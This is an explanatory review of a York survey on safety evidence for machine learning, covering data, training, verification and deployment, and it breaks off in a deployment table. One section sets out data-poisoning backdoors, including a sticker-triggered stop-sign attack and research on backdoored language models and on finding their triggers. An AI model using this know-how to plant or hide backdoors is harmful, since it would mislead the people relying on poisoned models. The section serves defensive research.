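# "Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle": York's survey of safety evidence for machine learning

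## What the survey set out to do, and its four-stage picture of machine learning

In machine learning (ML), a training algorithm adjusts a software model until its outputs fit a set of example data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods that can provide evidence that such a model is safe enough for its intended use. It focuses on safety-critical systems, where a fault can hurt people. A blurred smartphone photo or an odd word in an automatic translation matters little, but a comparable error in a medical diagnosis or a self-driving car may do irreversible harm.

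Conventional safety-critical software comes with a detailed specification, which checkers compare with the code. Engineers break a high-level requirement into smaller ones until the design is detailed enough to code from. Rob Ashmore (2019), in the University of York's *The importance of intent*, shows how much work this takes using the aviation rule that a jet's thrust reversers must be available only when the aircraft is on the ground. Programmers cannot code "on the ground" directly. A first version puts a weight switch on each main undercarriage strut and requires a signal from both. But a switch can break, so a second version also accepts a signal from one switch if a wheel is spinning above some speed. This version can still fail, because crosswinds can put all the weight on one strut and the wheel may slide instead of turning on a wet runway.

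A learnt model has no such chain of smaller requirements behind it. Its developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, and the training data take the place of the specification. Much of the method's appeal is that it works where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot describe it precisely, but this also leaves assessors with less to check the model against. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, note that programmers build ordinary software deductively, by writing rules down, while ML infers its rules from data, and the resulting system lacks a complete specification. Ashmore still advises thinking through the awkward cases, such as the broken switch and the wet runway, and then asking how the training data represent each one and how the tests address it. He concedes that the answers may be hard to get, because collecting data on some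 system failures is difficult or even unethical.

### Assurance and the safety case

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, the University of York research programme behind the survey, defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property" in its *Body of Knowledge definitions*. In the survey, that property is safety, and assurance means producing the evidence that justifies the confidence. A safety case presents that evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The survey uses the wider term "assurance case", which can cover properties other than safety.

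Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a self-driving car for British roads, and the car uses a learnt model to classify road signs. The safety case starts with the claim that the whole car is acceptably safe on those roads. This depends partly on a narrower claim that the sign classifier is accurate enough for the car's purposes, which the developers support with test results on photographs not used in training. An assessor may then ask whether any of those photographs show signs covered in snow. If none do, the developers have to find more evidence or restrict the claim to roads without snow. Their argument matters as much as the test score, because it has to explain why accuracy on these photographs is a reason to trust the car.

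### The authors and the York programme

Ashmore worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the UK's Ministry of Defence, and wrote the paper as a visiting fellow of the York programme. Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson belonged to both the programme and the university. The programme funded part of the work.

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds engineering research and safety, provided most of the money for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The University of York (2017) announced £10m from the foundation and £2m from the university for work on the safety of robotics and autonomous systems, to begin in January 2018 under John McDermid, a specialist in software safety. A review published by the foundation in 2016 had named assurance and regulation among the biggest obstacles to benefiting from such systems. According to the announcement,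 some of the organisations developing the technology did not know established safety engineering practice. By the time the programme closed in 2023, it had funded 26 demonstrator projects and published 169 peer-reviewed papers, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The same two partners launched a successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, in April 2024. The centre describes itself as a £10m partnership and prioritises shipping, health and social care, and cars.

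Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 10 May 2019. That July, a programme notice, *Assuring the machine learning lifecycle* (2019), invited comments while the paper was under review. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the refereed article, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), online on 25 May 2021. Some bibliographies list it as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2022) because the printed issue has a later date.

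York began using the survey's material before the journal published it. In April 2020 the programme released the first guidance in its Body of Knowledge, a free online collection for developers and regulators, announced in *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020). One part of that collection, *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML* by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, repeats the survey's account of the ML lifecycle almost word for word and refers readers to the preprint for details. The page that frames this guidance, the programme's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, sets only three sub-objectives, for training data, learning and verification. It has no sub-objective for deployment, the survey's fourth stage, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson cover in the general guidance instead. AMLAS, a later offshoot of the survey, is a six-stage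 procedure for building safety cases.

### The four stages

The lifecycle starts from requirements that somebody else has already written, and none of its four stages includes an activity for deriving them. The car's designers, for example, decide that it must drive in the UK, and from this they derive the requirement that its sign classifier must recognise British signs.

**Data Management** turns the requirements into data sets. Developers collect samples from the real world or a simulation and preprocess them, for instance by resizing images to match or adding labels. Where samples are scarce, or too costly or dangerous to collect, developers augment the set, usually by deriving new samples from existing ones. Throughout the stage, they analyze the data to find what is still missing. The stage produces a data set for the development team and a separate verification set that an independent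 team can use.

**Model Learning** uses the development team's data. An engineer chooses a type of model and constructs a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. Training then searches for internal parameters that make the loss small. The engineer also chooses hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, and may start from a model already trained for a related task (transfer learning). If the trained model performs well enough, it goes on to the next stage. Otherwise, work returns to Data Management with what the survey calls a performance deficit report, which guides the collection or repair of data.

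**Model Verification** checks whether the trained model handles inputs that were not used in training. The requirements must first be encoded as tests and, where possible, as mathematical properties. Testers run the model on the verification set and compute its error. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive checking by computer, can establish that the model satisfies a stated property or produce a counterexample. The verification result includes the outcomes of both testing and formal verification. If the model fails, the developers return to Data Management or Model Learning, and the content of the result determines which activities they must repeat.

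**Model Deployment** starts with the verified model and the evidence for it. Engineers connect the model to the sensors that feed it and the components that act on its outputs, monitor it in operation, and update it. The Body of Knowledge guidance adds that some applications may need weekly or even nightly updates. The running system gathers new data, which can go back to Data Management to train the next version, so the lifecycle has no natural end. Ashmore and colleagues cover the assurance of putting a model into a system but not the assurance of the whole system, which they consider too large for one paper.

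ML developers and software engineers both need to read the survey, but they use the word "validation" differently. ML developers mean frequently checking a model during training, on held-back data, to tune the training algorithm. Software engineers mean an independent assessment of whether a finished system meets its users' needs. A safety assessor who hears that a model "passed validation" could easily assume it had been independently assessed when it had only been checked during training.

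The verification set has to be kept from the developers. Each time they look at their validation results and adjust a hyperparameter, they fit the model a little more closely to the validation data, and after many rounds a good validation score is weak evidence about new inputs. The same would happen with the verification set if anyone tuned against it. The survey gives a further reason, which is that verifiers may want to include samples chosen to probe a particular weakness, and these would be out of place in training data.

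Most of the safety-critical systems the survey considers are autonomous, so it places the finished model inside a standard control loop for them, monitor-analyse-plan-execute (MAPE). Sensors monitor the surroundings. Analysis turns the raw readings into something meaningful, such as a patient's blood sugar level or the judgement that the object ahead is a bike. Planning selects an action, and execution carries it out, which changes the surroundings, and the loop begins again. Learnt models are used in analysis and planning, usually alongside conventional software. The sign classifier is part of analysis, so if it misreads a speed limit, the planner will choose a speed based on the wrong limit, even if the planner itself works well.

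### How the survey is organised, and how far to trust its coverage

Each stage gets the same treatment. The authors state the desiderata, meaning the properties that the stage's product should have if it is to support a safety case. They go through the methods for achieving each property, then gather the methods into a table that matches every one to the activities where engineers use it and to the desiderata it supports, fully or in part. Research gaps go into a second table as open challenges, each with a code such as DM01 for the first one in Data Management. The May 2019 text has these totals:

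| Stage | Desiderata | Methods tabulated | Open challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Management | 4 | 18 | 11 |
| Model Learning | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| Model Verification | 3 | 19 | 8 |
| Model Deployment | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 62 | 35 |

The number of challenges is a poor measure of how much work remains, because their scope varies. One may be a narrow statistical task, while another may be as broad as checking whether a data set covers everything a system will meet in use.

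Ashmore and colleagues call their paper the first survey of methods for obtaining safety evidence for ML components. They support the claim by describing the limits of the closest earlier works. Huang and colleagues covered testing and formal verification thoroughly, but only for deep neural networks, and said little about the other stages. García and Fernández surveyed safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. This is only one type of ML, and their survey falls within the Model Learning stage. Salay and Czarnecki came closest, with a method for assuring ML in cars that addresses several stages, but it is limited to that industry and to learning from labelled examples, and it typically names one supporting method per activity.

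On those terms the claim is fair, though it depends on the breadth of the lifecycle. The comparison omits a relevant review of verification and validation for safety-critical ML, by Borg et al. in the *Journal of Automotive Software Engineering*, from about the same time. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 article cites it, but its subject is narrower, so the omission does not invalidate the claim.

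Borg et al. are more useful as a contrast in method. They built up their literature by "snowballing", following references backwards and forwards from known papers in a way others could repeat. They also held workshops with automotive experts and checked their findings through an industrial survey. Ashmore and colleagues cite more than 180 works and write that they derived the desiderata from the research they cover, which spans over two decades. But in the 2019 text they do not name their databases or search terms, or give a rule for including or excluding papers.

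This matters most where the survey reports little or no research. When a column of a table is nearly empty, a reader cannot tell whether researchers neglected the topic or the authors missed the work. The desiderata have a similar weakness, because another team could read the same papers and list twelve properties, or twenty. They are best read as the considered judgement of three people who know safety engineering well, and the strength of each challenge depends on the technical reasons given for it.

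The abstract of the 2021 article, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describes the same plan of desiderata, methods and challenges and mentions no search procedure either. The revised paper no longer cites García and Fernández or the survey by Huang and colleagues, so the comparison with earlier surveys was probably shortened or moved to the supplementary appendix. New references include a 2019 technique for scanning neural networks for backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants) and a 2019 method for proving that models built from decision trees resist hostile inputs. Both relate to problems that the preprint listed as open, so the article's list of challenges may differ from the 35 of May 2019.

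## Data and training: what the survey asks for and what it found missing

In the May 2019 text, 21 of the 35 open challenges concern data and training. They follow from the properties Ashmore and colleagues think a data set and a trained model should have.

### Four properties of a good data set

Anything missing from the training data is in effect missing from the specification. Ashmore and colleagues want data sets to be Relevant, Complete, Balanced and Accurate.

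Relevant data match the behaviour developers want in the operational domain, which is the set of inputs a model will receive in its intended use. German road signs would not be Relevant for a car that will drive in the UK. Complete data cover that domain with suitable combinations of features. The survey's counterexample is a set of animal pictures in which the type of animal correlates with the background. If every cow stands on grass, for example, a model can pass its tests by recognising the grass instead of the cow.

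Data are balanced when no class or feature value has too few samples relative to the others. Accurate data are free of measurement errors, which can come from a poor sensor, a wrong label or a bug in the software that collects the samples. Even careful labellers can disagree when categories have unclear boundaries. For example, one may label a person walking astride a bicycle as a "pedestrian" and another as a "cyclist".

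Balanced and Complete are easy to confuse. Developers can check balance by looking at the data set alone, but to check completeness they have to compare it with the world. Suppose they have collected 1,000 photographs to train a model to tell 30 mph signs from 50 mph signs:

| | In town | In open country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph signs | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 50 mph signs | 0 | 500 | 500 |
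| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The set is balanced, with equal totals for each sign and each setting. But a model could classify every photograph correctly by detecting buildings and ignoring the number on the sign. At the edge of a village, where a 30 mph sign may stand among fields, this model would probably output 50. The two empty cells matter because such signs exist on real roads, which counting the photographs would not show.

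### The four input spaces

Ashmore and colleagues define four spaces to specify what a data set should cover. The input domain, I, contains every input the model's software can accept. For greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, I has 256^65,536 members, a number with almost 158,000 digits. Nearly all of these images look like static.

The other three spaces lie inside I. The operational domain, O, is described above. The failure domain, F, contains the inputs that can arrive when another part of the system has failed. A fly on the camera lens belongs in O because flies are part of the environment, while a cracked lens belongs in F because the crack is a fault. The adversarial domain, A, contains the inputs an attacker might supply. These include adversarial examples, in which a small change that would not fool a person makes the model give a wrong answer.

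When the inputs have a few measurable features, developers can search the input space I for large empty hyper-rectangles, which are boxes defined by one range for each feature. For photographs of signs, the search might find no samples taken from more than 50 metres away at a brightness below 30 on a scale of 100. The developers can then collect or create some. If the system receives an input from the middle of the box during operation, it should detect that the model has no training data there. The search helps less with raw pixels, because practically every box is empty in 65,536 dimensions.

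Completeness across O is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of everything a car will meet. One approach is situation coverage, which Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed at York in 2015 for testing autonomous robots. Developers draw up a catalogue of situations and check how many of them the data include. Five kinds of weather, four light levels and six types of road would give 120 combinations. This only measures coverage of situations in the catalogue, so a data set could include all 120 combinations and still have no examples of snow stuck to the signs.

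Augmentation can fill gaps that developers know about. For example, a generative adversarial network (GAN) can learn how the samples in each class are distributed and generate new ones. But a GAN learns from existing data, so its output is weak evidence about conditions that nobody has photographed. In 2019 the survey listed measuring completeness across O as an open challenge (DM04).

For F, engineers can use the system's design to list the failures that would change the model's input. They can leave out those the system already handles, for example by discarding images from a camera that fails its built-in test. Collecting real samples of the rest is often expensive or dangerous, so most samples will have to be artificial, and Ashmore and colleagues knew of no verifiable way to make them (DM05). For A, developers can try the known attacks, along with malformed inputs such as a value that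 is not a number. A model that withstands them all may still fail against an attack nobody has invented yet (DM06).

### Good scores from bad data

Data leakage occurs when the training data contain information that the system will not have when it is used. For example, patient identifiers have no medical meaning, but patients who already have a diagnosis may have distinctive ones, perhaps because a specialist clinic issued them. A diagnostic model can then score well by detecting the clinic's identifiers, but it will do badly on new patients who have not been there. Ashmore and colleagues recommended using only features from which one could legitimately infer the answer, and treating a surprisingly strong correlation as a warning. They did not think these measures solved the problem, which they listed as DM03.

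Unbalanced classes can also make a poor model look good. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 patients have a disease. A model that calls everyone healthy misses every sick patient but is right 9,900 times, an accuracy of 99%. A model that finds 90 of the sick patients and wrongly flags 500 healthy ones is right 90 + 9,400 = 9,490 times, an accuracy of only 94.9%.

Averaging the accuracy within each class gives a more sensible ranking. The model that labels everyone healthy scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, and the screening model scores (90% + 94.9%) / 2, or about 92.5%. Developers can also duplicate samples of the rare class, drop some samples of the common one, or give the rare class more weight during training, though weighting can be ineffective for deep networks that train for a long time.

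Class imbalance is easy to find by counting the examples in each class. Small disjuncts, which are small, isolated regions of the input domain containing a single class, are much harder to find (DM07). Features can also be unbalanced. For example, nearly all the participants in a study that relies on volunteers may be between 20 and 40. This is easy to see in the data, but in 2019 it was an open question how such an imbalance affects a model (DM08) and how to correct for it (DM09).

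A model trained on simulated data may learn the quirks of the simulator, and simulator bugs have already affected some learnt systems. Developers therefore need evidence that the simulator works correctly and that its output resembles the real world. The survey listed both as open problems for complex simulations.

### Four properties of a good model

Ashmore and colleagues want a trained model to be Performant, Robust, Reusable and Interpretable.

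A Performant model does well on measures that matter for the system that will use it. Most classifiers output a score, and developers choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positive cases the model finds against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags as the threshold changes. At its current threshold, the screening model finds 90% of sick patients and flags 5% of healthy ones. With a lower threshold, it might find 98% and flag 20%. Among 100 sick and 9,900 healthy patients, that would mean 2 missed patients and 1,980 false alarms.

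Which threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the current threshold causes 10 × 100 + 500 = 1,500 units of harm and the lower one causes 2 × 100 + 1,980 = 2,180, so the current one is better. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the totals are 10,500 and 3,980, and the lower threshold is better. Developers can also combine several models from the ROC curve, but then they have to choose the trade-off during training, and the right trade-off may change if the environment does. The survey listed postponing this choice until the system is running as open challenge ML02.

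Robust models keep working when inputs differ from the training data, for instance on a flooded road or after a sensor fails. One common check is k-fold cross-validation. With 1,000 photographs and k = 5, developers train on 800 and test on the other 200, repeat until each photograph has been tested once, and average the five errors. This helps expose a model that has merely memorised its training data, but not a gap that affects the whole collection. On the 1,000 speed-limit photographs above, a model that detects buildings could get a perfect score in all five rounds.

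Regularisation discourages a model from fitting noise. In ridge regression, training minimises L(w) + λΣwᵢ², where L is the usual error, the wᵢ are the model's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Dropout, a popular method for deep networks, ignores a different random set of neurons at each training step so that the model does not depend too much on any one of them. These methods often improve results on new data, and developers can use them without knowing how those data will differ from the training data. Because the methods do not target specific differences, their use gives an assessor little idea of whether the model can cope with fog or only with slightly noisy pixels.

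A Reusable model, or part of one, can be used in a system it was not built for. The survey suggests that a network trained to recognise faces at a login screen might help detect tired operators. In transfer learning, developers can keep the layers that pick out features such as eyes and noses and retrain only the layers that turn those features into an output. This saves a lot of computing time, and some of the original safety evidence may still apply if its assumptions hold in the new setting.

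Faults can carry over too. To support this, Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg on BadNets, which are networks with hidden backdoors. A team that downloads a model may therefore import a problem that isn't in its own data, and in 2019 there was no general way to establish that an existing model was free of faults (ML08).

An Interpretable model provides material that helps people analyse its output. A decision tree, for example, can help explain why a car handed control back to its driver. Local methods explain a single decision, which is useful after an accident. Global methods apply to the whole model, so people can reason about decisions it has not yet made. For the speed-limit model, a local method might show whether buildings determined the output for one photograph, but showing that they never do would take a global method. The survey found no global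 method that gave people useful insight into complex models (ML09), and no systematic way to get from local explanations to global conclusions (ML10). Developers can choose a model simple enough to understand directly, but this often reduces accuracy.

### The gaps as they stood in 2019

The survey assigns each open challenge to the property it affects most:

| Property | Open challenges, May 2019 |
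|---|---|
| Relevant | DM01 detecting backdoors in data; DM02 showing that synthetic data suit the operational domain; DM03 detecting and correcting leakage |
| Complete | DM04 measuring coverage of O; DM05 drawing samples from F; DM06 measuring coverage of A |
| Balanced | DM07 finding small disjuncts; DM08 understanding the effect of feature imbalance; DM09 correcting for it |
| Accurate | DM10 keeping several human collectors or labellers consistent; DM11 verifying a complex simulation |
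| Performant | ML01 choosing measures that represent the operating context; ML02 weighing several objectives at run time; ML03 using context to guide hyperparameter tuning; ML04 understanding how hyperparameters affect performance |
| Robust | ML05 separating the effects of different disturbances; ML06 inferring robustness in context from test metrics |
| Reusable | ML07 identifying similar operating contexts; ML08 ensuring that existing models are free of faults |
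| Interpretable | ML09 global methods for complex models; ML10 inferring global properties from local cases |

Most of the 13 Model Learning methods that Ashmore and colleagues tabulated served performance and robustness, and only three fully supported reuse. The few that helped with reuse or interpretability tended to restrict the type of model. Ashmore and colleagues thought such methods were scarce because the need for both became prominent only after deep learning had made models much more complex. Few of the data methods supported accuracy. They suspected that researchers paid little attention to collecting and labelling data because so many used ready-made data sets such as ImageNet.

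Half of the Model Learning challenges (ML01, ML03, ML05, ML06 and ML07) concern the context in which the model will operate. This is not very surprising, because researchers can improve a benchmark score without knowing anything about British roads, but they need that knowledge to choose the right measure for a car driven in Britain.

### Detecting backdoors since 2019

An attacker who can add samples to a training set can plant a backdoor, for example by adding pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers on them, labelled as 50 mph signs. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes its tests, but it outputs "50 mph" for a stop sign with a sticker. For pre-existing data, Ashmore and colleagues could only recommend trustworthy sources and strong protection in transit.

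Researchers have since proposed many defences, but few that clean the data before training. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Nearly 60% of the defences worked on the model after training and another 33% during it, while methods applied before training and hybrid methods each made up less than 5%. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). When Abad and colleagues tried a selection on harder data and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

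The detector that Yang, Huang and colleagues describe in *SCR* (November 2026) does much better, at least on small images. They train a classifier on the suspect data and record the activity of one of its inner layers for each image. They approximate this activity with a weighted average of the activity for 30 trusted images of the same class, then subtract the approximation. For a clean image, the remainder should mostly reflect features peculiar to that image. Poisoned images share a trigger, so their remainders tend to point in the same direction. The detector picks out any class where this common direction is unusually strong and flags the images that lie too far along it.

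Across twelve kinds of attack, the detector found on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned images in each of three data sets, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. Each of the eight earlier detectors in the comparison failed against at least one attack on every data set. If 1% of the images in a set are poisoned, a 2% false-alarm rate means discarding about two clean images for every poisoned one. That loss seems acceptable, since models retrained on the remaining data were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean data.

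The detector's assumptions are a bigger problem for a safety case. It requires that developers already have some images they trust and that the attacker targets a single class, because it finds that class by comparing it with the others. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several classes to future work. A high detection rate against known attacks also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch new ones. *RPP* (2026) presents a certified detector of poisoned samples, meaning one with a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions, and reports no known predecessor.

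Large language models are harder to protect, partly because their training data come from all over the web. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples whatever the scale, so adding more clean data does little to protect the model. A team using someone else's model may not have its training data. To study this situation, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors in *ToxScreen*. In their setup, the defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but not what triggers it.

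Hughes and colleagues' most successful method inserted about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations. The test was generous because they had put the trigger on the list of candidates. Some of their backdoors have no trigger word, such as one that makes a model negative about a particular person whenever that person comes up. No method reliably found every backdoor.

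Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) offers defenders some theoretical comfort. It considers an attacker who teaches a model a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned data. If training can teach the rule to the attacker's model, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot get into the model this way. But the defender must already have examples of the trigger, and Kaneko does not address how to discover that a backdoor exists, so DM01 remains open in general. The makers of a sign classifier can now screen their data for some attacks, but they still need the 2019 advice about trustworthy sources.

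### Explaining a whole model

The most ambitious work on ML09 is in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what a trained network computes internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review Apollo Research compiled from the views of many contributors, predicts that progress will provide greater assurance about how AI systems behave, but says researchers have many problems to solve before most of the practical benefits arrive.

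*Unboxing the Black Box* (November 2025) gives a blunter assessment, describing a field whose methods can dissect toy models or small fragments of larger networks, but have seen little use outside research and cannot yet feasibly tackle real-world problems. By that account, ML09 was still open at the end of 2025. Even a full description of a network's computations might not resolve ML09, because Ashmore and colleagues wanted explanations that make sense in the operating context, which for a car means roads, weather and signs.

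Researchers also had no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is complete or faithful to the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* warns that people can mistake their own interpretation of a model for an account of what it computes. If a developer put such an interpretation into a safety case, the assessor would have no agreed test for detecting the mistake.

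## Checking the model and putting it to use

A speed-limit model that detects buildings instead of reading signs can finish training with an excellent score. Model Verification should reveal this flaw before anyone installs the model in a car, and Model Deployment should limit the damage if verification misses it.

### Three properties of a good verification result

Ashmore and colleagues want verification results to be Comprehensive, Contextually Relevant and Comprehensible. Comprehensive results cover all the requirements and operating conditions, as well as the properties from earlier stages, such as the completeness of the data. Contextually Relevant results concern changes that matter to the system. For a car, that means a change in the weather rather than in image contrast. Comprehensible results let engineers and regulators understand what the verifiers established and under which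 assumptions. If the model failed, they also include enough detail to fix it.

| Property | Open challenges, May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive | MV01 detecting and preventing typical errors; MV02 finding coverage measures that theory and experiment both support; MV03 formal verification of models other than neural networks |
| Contextually Relevant | MV04 mapping requirements to model features; MV05 a general framework for generating synthetic tests; MV06 mapping the states of a reinforcement learner to real situations |
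| Comprehensible | MV07 using the counterexamples from formal verification to improve models; MV08 general methods for using failures to guide training |

Testers of conventional safety-critical software know from decades of experience to look for numeric overflows and similar faults. Testers of ML have a shorter list of known errors, which includes overfitting and backdoors, and they seldom have reliable ways to detect and correct them (MV01). A team that misunderstands a requirement may also build the same mistake into its data, loss function and tests, so the survey recommends that someone independent derive the test cases.

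### Measuring what the tests cover

For ordinary software, testers measure branch coverage, the share of decision points in the code where the tests have followed every branch. If a program brakes when an obstacle is less than ten metres away, the tests should include one distance below ten metres and one above.

This measure is nearly useless for a neural network. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose code passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A single photograph will almost certainly send positive numbers to some neurons and negative numbers to others, so one test is enough to cover both branches. The learnt behaviour depends on the weights, so a good network and a bad one can run the same code.

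Testers can instead measure data coverage, for example by counting how many of the 120 combinations of weather, light and road appear in the tests. They can also measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Tests that activate 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons reveal little about behaviour that depends on the other 100.

Neurons also work in combination, and ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering only the combinations within small groups, and a tool called DeepCT applies it to neural networks. If testers can freely set ten on/off factors, for example, six well-chosen tests cover every combination of settings for every pair.

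Ashmore and colleagues accepted the theoretical case for covering more of the data but found no demonstration of how much it helps in practice. Without one, nobody could justify a pass mark of 70% or 95%, and they doubted that one threshold would suit every application (MV02). An assessor can use a coverage figure to find untested parts of a model, but not to conclude that the testing was sufficient.

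### Proving that a model is robust

Formal verification can cover a whole region of inputs at once. The property it usually checks is local robustness. For an input x and a radius ε, a tool tries to prove that the model gives every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε the same label as x.

Suppose the distance is the largest change to any one colour value, and ε is one shade, or 1/255 of the scale. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and each can stay the same, go up one shade or go down one. The region therefore contains up to 3^3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

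Exact methods, such as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, express the network as constraints and search for an input in the region that gets a different label. They either find a counterexample or prove that none exists. But each ReLU can be on or off, so 50 undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^50 cases, about a quadrillion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In practice, exact tools may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

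Abstract interpretation avoids the search by over-approximating the network's outputs. It computes a simple set that contains every output the network could produce for the region, and perhaps some it could not. If no output in the set corresponds to a wrong label, the model is robust in that region. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the wrong label may come from an output the network could not produce.

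In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels, z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only a range for each quantity gets −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore −4 to 4 for z. If the safety requirement is that z never exceeds 3, this method cannot confirm that the requirement holds, even though it does.

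Splitting the region can make the proof work. Cutting both input ranges at zero gives four smaller boxes. Where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, y₁ lies between 0 and 2 and y₂ between −1 and 1, so z is at most 3. The same method shows that z is also at most 3 in the other three boxes, which completes the proof. Tools that combine over-approximation with repeated splitting can reach a definite answer given enough time, but the number of boxes may become very large.

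### What verification tools can handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verification tools on common problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools had at most six hours for the whole set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes these properties as covering changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

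Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. The competition includes two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, which their designers kept shallow and narrow. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties set for them. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but few false proofs would show up on this benchmark because the designers had filtered out most cases with counterexamples. On other problems, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

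The results for traffic signs are more sobering. No tool proved any of the 45 properties tested on three sign-recognition networks, which had between 0.9 and 1.7 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties. These counterexamples are useful, but they are evidence against using those networks in a car.

One image classifier in the competition was trained to be robust and classifies about 85% of its test images correctly. In a separate run with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved it robust on only 60% of the images and ran out of time on another 14%.

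Verification tools can also contain bugs. In the main track, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, received 94 penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, received none. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that others could check. Ashmore and colleagues had similar concerns about the software libraries used for training, where repeated tuning can hide a programming error.

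Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split one large layer between two graphics processors and cut the peak memory on each from about 27 gigabytes to 13.5, but splitting deeper networks this way made the bounds much looser. Most of the research still concerns neural networks, as it did in 2019. The main exception in the survey was VoRF, a verifier for random forests (collections of decision trees that vote).

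### Fog, forests and mathematical distance

The survey's main objection to these proofs is that a small mathematical distance may not correspond to any change that matters on the road. Fog might lighten a dark pixel by 50 shades, which is 50 times the change allowed in the example above. Developers cannot simply increase ε enough to cover fog. Once ε reaches half the scale, the region around every photograph includes a plain grey image, for which no speed limit is correct.

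The proofs also assume that the right answer changes smoothly, which is not always true. When two aircraft are approaching each other, a slight change in position may switch the right advice from "turn left" to "turn right".

Work on language models runs into the same difficulty. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified outputs of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, and knew of no earlier end-to-end verification at that size. They varied the numbers that represent the words in a short text. By their calibration, typical changes were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word or word fragment, so the range of changes they verified doesn't include any rewording, or even a typing error. Their results for the whole model are weaker than a full proof because they rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, with a safety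 margin.

DeepTest, one of the survey's partial solutions, adds realistic changes such as fog or lens distortion to driving images and uses neuron coverage to guide the choice of new tests. The altered images need no new labels because the model's output should be the same as for the originals. DeepRoad does something similar with images from a generative adversarial network. Both methods trade mathematical guarantees for relevance to real conditions, and both were built for driving. The survey found no general framework for other applications (MV05).

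Another method collects failures in a table, with columns for features such as the car model, the surroundings and the brightness, to make them easier to understand. A pattern in the rows may show that a model misses "white cars driving away from us on forest roads", so the developers know which photographs to collect. A counterexample in which 3,000 colour values have each moved by one shade gives no such guidance (MV07). Even a clear pattern helps mainly with the data, because there was no comparable method for deciding how to change the type of model or its hyperparameters (MV08).

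### Three properties of a deployed model

Ashmore and colleagues want a deployed model to be Fit-for-Purpose, Tolerated and Adaptable. A Fit-for-Purpose model suits the system it is in, but may be unfit for another. They consider occasional wrong outputs unavoidable, and call a model Tolerated if the system around it can cope with them. An Adaptable model is easy to change after deployment.

| Property | Open challenges, May 2019 |
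|---|---|
| Fit-for-Purpose | MD01 detecting distribution shift in time; MD02 recording what accident investigators need |
| Tolerated | MD03 measuring confidence in an output; MD04 defining monitors that are flexible enough; MD05 understanding how independent models trained on the same data can be |
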